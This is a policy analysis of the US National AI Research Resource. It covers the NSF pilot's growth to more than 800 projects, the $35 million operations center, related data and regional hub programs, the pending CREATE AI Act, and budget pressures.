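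Stanford HAI (2022), which supported the resource, warned that admitting small businesses at launch could delay it, even if only those with federal grants were eligible. Federal agencies made 5,000 to 7,000 awards a year under the main grant programs for such companies. The Task Force kept grant-holding businesses among the primary users but gave priority to academic researchers.

### The 2023 edition of Strategy 5

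Four months after the final plan, the government revised its research strategy again. Strategy 5 of the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) kept its title but gained a fourth heading, on shared computing and hardware. It now begins by linking progress in AI to "data and computation", whereas the 2016 text began with data.

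The new edition cites the Task Force's plan both in the introduction to Strategy 5 and under the new heading. One sentence, on how to expand access to computing, is almost identical to a sentence in that plan. The overlap is unsurprising, because three of the four co-chairs of the council's subcommittee on machine learning and AI had served on the Task Force. One of them, Elham Tabassi of NIST, also helped write the new edition. The federal plan had also influenced the Task Force, which listed the plan's parts, including Strategy 5, in its interim report and said that a NAIRR could support several of them.

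Data still gets the most coverage. The National Science and Technology Council called the documentation and curation of datasets "mostly inadequate" and suggested common access agreements, so that researchers would not face different rules at every agency. It also recommended using computer-generated synthetic data where privacy or scarcity rules out real records.

The section on "commercial and public interests" mostly covered data repositories in 2016 and now covers testing. The new text argues that some tests, especially of large models, are too expensive for any one company or laboratory to pursue alone, and that federal testbeds could fill the gap. The 2016 plan made a similar argument about underinvestment in data. Like the original Strategy 5, the new text on computing and testing has no budget or deadline.

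## What have the pilot and the operations center delivered?

Congress has not funded the $2.6 billion network that the Task Force designed. Instead, the NSF has run a smaller pilot since January 2024, using donated services and machines it already supported. By September 2026, the NSF counted more than 800 research projects. That month it announced an operations center to turn the pilot into a lasting program. The center is only three months old, so almost all the results come from the pilot.

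### How the pilot works

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI led the NSF to launch the pilot in January 2024. Axios (2024) reported that it was planned to run for two years. President Trump later revoked the order, but an NSF spokesman said in 2025 that the pilot was still running, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*.

By September 2025, the NSF was working with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), its solicitation for bids to run the operations center. The private partners, which include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, contribute computing time, data, AI models, licensed software and expertise rather than cash. The NSF could open the pilot quickly because it could add these contributions to supercomputers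 and support staff it was already paying for. But the supply of resources depends partly on what companies choose to give.

The pilot has four parts:

- **NAIRR Open** supports research that needs no special data protection.
- **NAIRR Secure** is for work on sensitive data, such as health records.
- **NAIRR Software** helps programs and tools work across the different platforms.
- **NAIRR Classroom** serves teachers and students.

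The first two correspond to the open and secure zones in the Task Force's design.

A team starts at the pilot's website, which has a catalog of openly available datasets, models and software. To get computing time or another limited resource, the team submits a request for review under one of the opportunities announced there. Staff then help successful applicants get started and answer their questions through a ticket system and office hours. The site also lists the awards, with the lead researchers' names and short descriptions of the work.

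### More than 800 projects

The pilot has grown quickly. NYU Tandon's *NAIRR ‘Essential’ to maintain US leadership in AI, experts say* reports that it had made more than 150 resource grants by the time of a House hearing. The hearing took place around March 2025, when a bill to make the NAIRR permanent returned to the House. In its first 18 months, the pilot reached more than 400 research teams and educators in 48 states, according to the NSF solicitation.

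The NSF's 2026 count is more than 800 research projects. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states, over the pilot's first two and a half years. The second figure may be higher because it includes people who used the resources for teaching. By either count, the pilot roughly doubled in a year.

The pilot is still far smaller than the planned system. The NSF says the pilot has supported "thousands of innovators and students", while the Task Force expected that system to serve at least 25,000 people at launch.

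The work ranges from agriculture and drug discovery to cybersecurity and education, according to NSF's September 2025 announcement. The agency has also funded demonstration projects that test new uses of the NAIRR or add to it. Some explore secure environments for sensitive data.

The NSF's announcements of September 2025 and September 2026 do not give the pilot's total computing capacity or the number of applications it refused, and they cite no independent evaluation. The NSF says the pilot has demonstrated both demand and impact, but the number of projects is weak evidence for either. Without the number of refusals, readers cannot tell whether 800 projects is close to the total demand or a small fraction of it. Showing impact would require an estimate of what the same teams would have done without the pilot.

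The Task Force had wanted $5 million a year for an outside evaluator. The NSF said in its solicitation only that it "may separately support an evaluation entity". The agency asked the operations center to develop its own measures of success, and suggested counting users, patents, startups and conference papers that acknowledge the NAIRR. One of the NAIRR's four goals is to advance "AI interpretability, security, and trust". Interpretability means understanding how a model arrives at its outputs. None of the suggested measures would directly show progress on that goal.

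### Fewer datasets and testbeds than computers

Strategy 5 asked for datasets, environments for training and testing, and open software. The NSF solicitation includes all three in its definition of NAIRR resources, which covers computing, data (including models and software), educational tools and testbeds. The pilot has made much less progress on data and testbeds than on computing.

NSF invited researchers to contribute datasets and selected ten, on subjects from microbiome research to terrain mapping. According to NSF, the operations center will integrate them into the pilot, so some of the work of making them usable remains. Ten is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of entries in the federal data catalog, but a few well-documented datasets can be more useful for AI than thousands of unprepared files. The 2016 plan criticized the quality of available data as much as the quantity.

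Testbeds have received the least attention. The NSF listed them among the NAIRR's resources but gave the operations center no separate task or milestone for them. The center's specific duties cover the website, outreach, and data, models and tools. If a field lacks a good simulator or a shared course for testing robots, the center can record the need but has no budget to build one.

*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, recommended funding programs that would turn AI research prototypes into working national resources. Researchers often build a simulator or a benchmark for one project and stop maintaining it when the grant ends. Such programs could keep the best ones running for everyone.

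### What the $35 million buys

The Trump administration kept the NAIRR when it replaced Biden's AI policy. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a lean and sustainable way to operate the resource, and on September 2, 2025, the NSF invited bids for a center to run it. Full proposals were due on February 4, 2026. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, so it ran past its planned end while the NSF chose a winner.

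The award went to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which leads the operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Frank Würthwein of the San Diego center directs the operations center. The Texas center's executive director, Dan Stanzione, had served on the Task Force.

Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025) overstated the center's budget. It reported that the NSF planned to spend $35 million annually for up to five years, or up to $175 million in total. The solicitation offered a single award of up to $35 million for the whole period, and Bruch confirms that San Diego received $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year.

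The NSF also restricted how the center could use the money. The center may not:

- carry out research projects of its own
- buy or run the main computers that researchers use, though it may operate supporting equipment
- hold competitions to choose and fund new resources

At first, the operations center will rely on other organizations' data repositories and search services instead of building its own. It will connect what others provide through a new website, user support and training. It will also help decide which datasets to admit by setting criteria for documentation and metadata (the information that describes a dataset). These criteria respond to a problem raised in the 2016 plan, poorly documented data.

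The Task Force had proposed $70 million for its operating entity in the first year and $60 million a year after that. The center has less than an eighth of the later annual amount, but the operating entity would have had more to do and many more people to serve. Separately funded teams still review applications, allocate resources and support users. The center has a year to propose how it would take over this work and two years to complete any transfer.

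The difference is clearest in the funding for data. The Task Force set aside $5 million a year, after the first year, for integrating and curating datasets, an amount that equals most of the operations center's entire annual budget. Neither budget includes the computers themselves. The Task Force wanted another $375 million a year for resource providers, and the operations center's award includes no equivalent funding.

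The center must submit a detailed plan to the NSF three months after the award, which is about now. It should replace the pilot's website by about September 2027, and the NSF will review the center's performance a year later. The center must also set up a forum whose users elect their own chair and board. If the work goes well, the NSF may renew the award for another five years.

### New money for data and regional hubs

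Three other NSF programs will contribute to the NAIRR. The first, Integrated Data Systems and Services, awarded $83 million in July 2026 to help scientists store, find, share and analyze data. Morgridge Institute for Research's *NSF announces investment to shape the nation’s future data backbone* (2026) describes one of the program's two largest projects, the Fabric for AI-Driven Science (FabAID). The institute leads the five-year project with the University of Wisconsin–Madison and five other universities. According to NSF (2026), they will connect data repositories to computing systems, including the NAIRR, so that researchers can reach and curate large scientific datasets more easily.

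This comes closer to the data repositories proposed in Strategy 5 than anything in the pilot does. Its funding is more than twice the operations center's five-year award, although it supports science in general, not only AI research.

The second program, Unlocking Dataset Value for AI-Enabled Scientific Discovery, aims to make existing scientific datasets more useful. It may help clean and label them.

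The third is about computing. The NSF plans to spend up to $100 million on regional hubs, in which universities team up with companies, charities and state governments. According to NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), the agency expects to make about ten awards of $4 million to $12 million each, usually over five years, with no more than one per state or region. Its money will cover coordination, technical staff and training, but the partners must find all the money for computing, data and software.

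In NSF's announcement, OSTP director Michael Kratsios argued that regional partners could pool resources to reach a scale that "no federal program" could achieve alone. The approach could attract a lot of outside money, and Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell have said they intend to support participants. But applicants must show that they already have the computing or are acquiring it, which favors states with wealthy universities or willing donors. NSF also wants hubs to serve smaller institutions and community colleges, which would help those in regions that win awards but not those in regions that cannot raise the money to apply. The first proposals were due on November 4, 2026.

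Through both the hubs and the operations center, the NSF is paying for people and coordination and leaving others to provide the machines. The Task Force had proposed spending more on machines than on people and coordination.

### The NAIRR still has no law of its own

No law permanently establishes the NAIRR. Members of Congress first tried to pass one in July 2023 with the CREATE AI Act, according to MeriTalk. The House Science Committee approved a version in September 2024, but it expired when that Congress ended. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer reintroduced the bill in March 2025, and four senators introduced their own version on April 29, 2026.

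On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee approved the House bill 29–0 after adding a requirement that the NAIRR's resources work together. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) showed no further action as of early September. The bill also got through committee in the last Congress, so committee approval has not been the obstacle.

The Senate text of the *CREATE AI Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would give the NSF a year to establish the NAIRR, which would have to include testbeds and models as well as computing, data, software and educational materials. The NSF could charge for access but would have to offer a free tier and publish an annual report on the NAIRR's progress.

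The Senate bill does not specify a funding amount. MeriTalk reports that under the House bill, agencies and companies would donate resources and Congress would not provide new funds. Either bill could make the NAIRR harder to abolish without expanding it.

Obernolte is also working with Representative Lori Trahan on a draft AI framework that would put the NAIRR into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The draft would also override many state AI laws. Including the NAIRR in it could give the program another route through Congress, but it would tie a program with unanimous committee support to a much more contentious issue.

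The AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act, also approved 29–0 on June 25, is closer to the original Strategy 5. It would have NIST write voluntary guidelines to help agencies prepare their datasets for training AI.

For now the NAIRR depends on annual spending bills. The fiscal 2026 agreement provided $30 million for the pilot, according to Federal Budget IQ. MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* describes this as new money. It is about 7 percent of the $440 million a year that the Task Force wanted, though the comparison leaves out donated services and the computers that agencies fund through other budgets.

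The NSF's own budget is less secure. For fiscal 2027 the president requested $4 billion for the agency, less than half of the $8.75 billion enacted for 2026, and a House subcommittee recommended $7 billion, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). The administration supports the NAIRR, so it might be cut less than other programs. But its users also need grants to pay their staff and students, and without them free computing time is of little use. The NSF had already terminated many grants from April 2025 onward, including some for AI research.

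The strategic plan that contains Strategy 5 has also lost some of its importance. In April 2025 the administration asked for public comments on a new edition, which NSF cited in its 2026 budget request. But when NSF announced the regional hubs the following year, it justified them with a July 2026 White House report, *Science: A New Golden Age*, and a memorandum on research priorities.

### Is it too small to matter?

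Klosowski (2026) notes in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* that companies produced more than 90 percent of the notable AI models that Stanford's 2026 AI Index tracked for 2025. Obernolte told the House committee that as computing needs grow, advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies". *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) describes the NAIRR and a related Energy Department program as necessary first steps but "only starting points", and warns that resources could continue to concentrate in a few companies.

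The gap in computing power between academics and companies is widening. Epoch AI measured fivefold annual growth in the computation used for the largest language model training runs. At that rate, these runs would now use roughly 100 times as much computation as when the pilot began, while the pilot's number of projects only doubled in its most recent year. It therefore makes little sense to judge the NAIRR by whether academics can match the companies' largest models.

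Much useful research does not require that. Klosowski argues that hospitals and universities know which questions matter in their own work and can test whether a model performs well outside the setting where it was developed. Hospitals that each see too few cases of a rare complication to study it alone could learn from one another's records while keeping control of their own. Testing or adapting an existing model usually takes a small fraction of the computing needed to train one from scratch, and teaching students takes even less.

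This reply is convincing for applied science and education, but less so for research on the most advanced models. Researchers need a model's parameters to study how it works internally. The leading US companies generally keep these private, and more computing time would not change that.

Open models would help more. The NSF is spending $75 million, and Nvidia another $77 million, on a project led by the Allen Institute for AI to develop fully open models for science, according to NSF. The NSF's share is more than twice the operations center's award. If the project succeeds, academics could inspect and modify a capable model without first paying to train it. The computing needed for that work is closer to what the NAIRR can offer.
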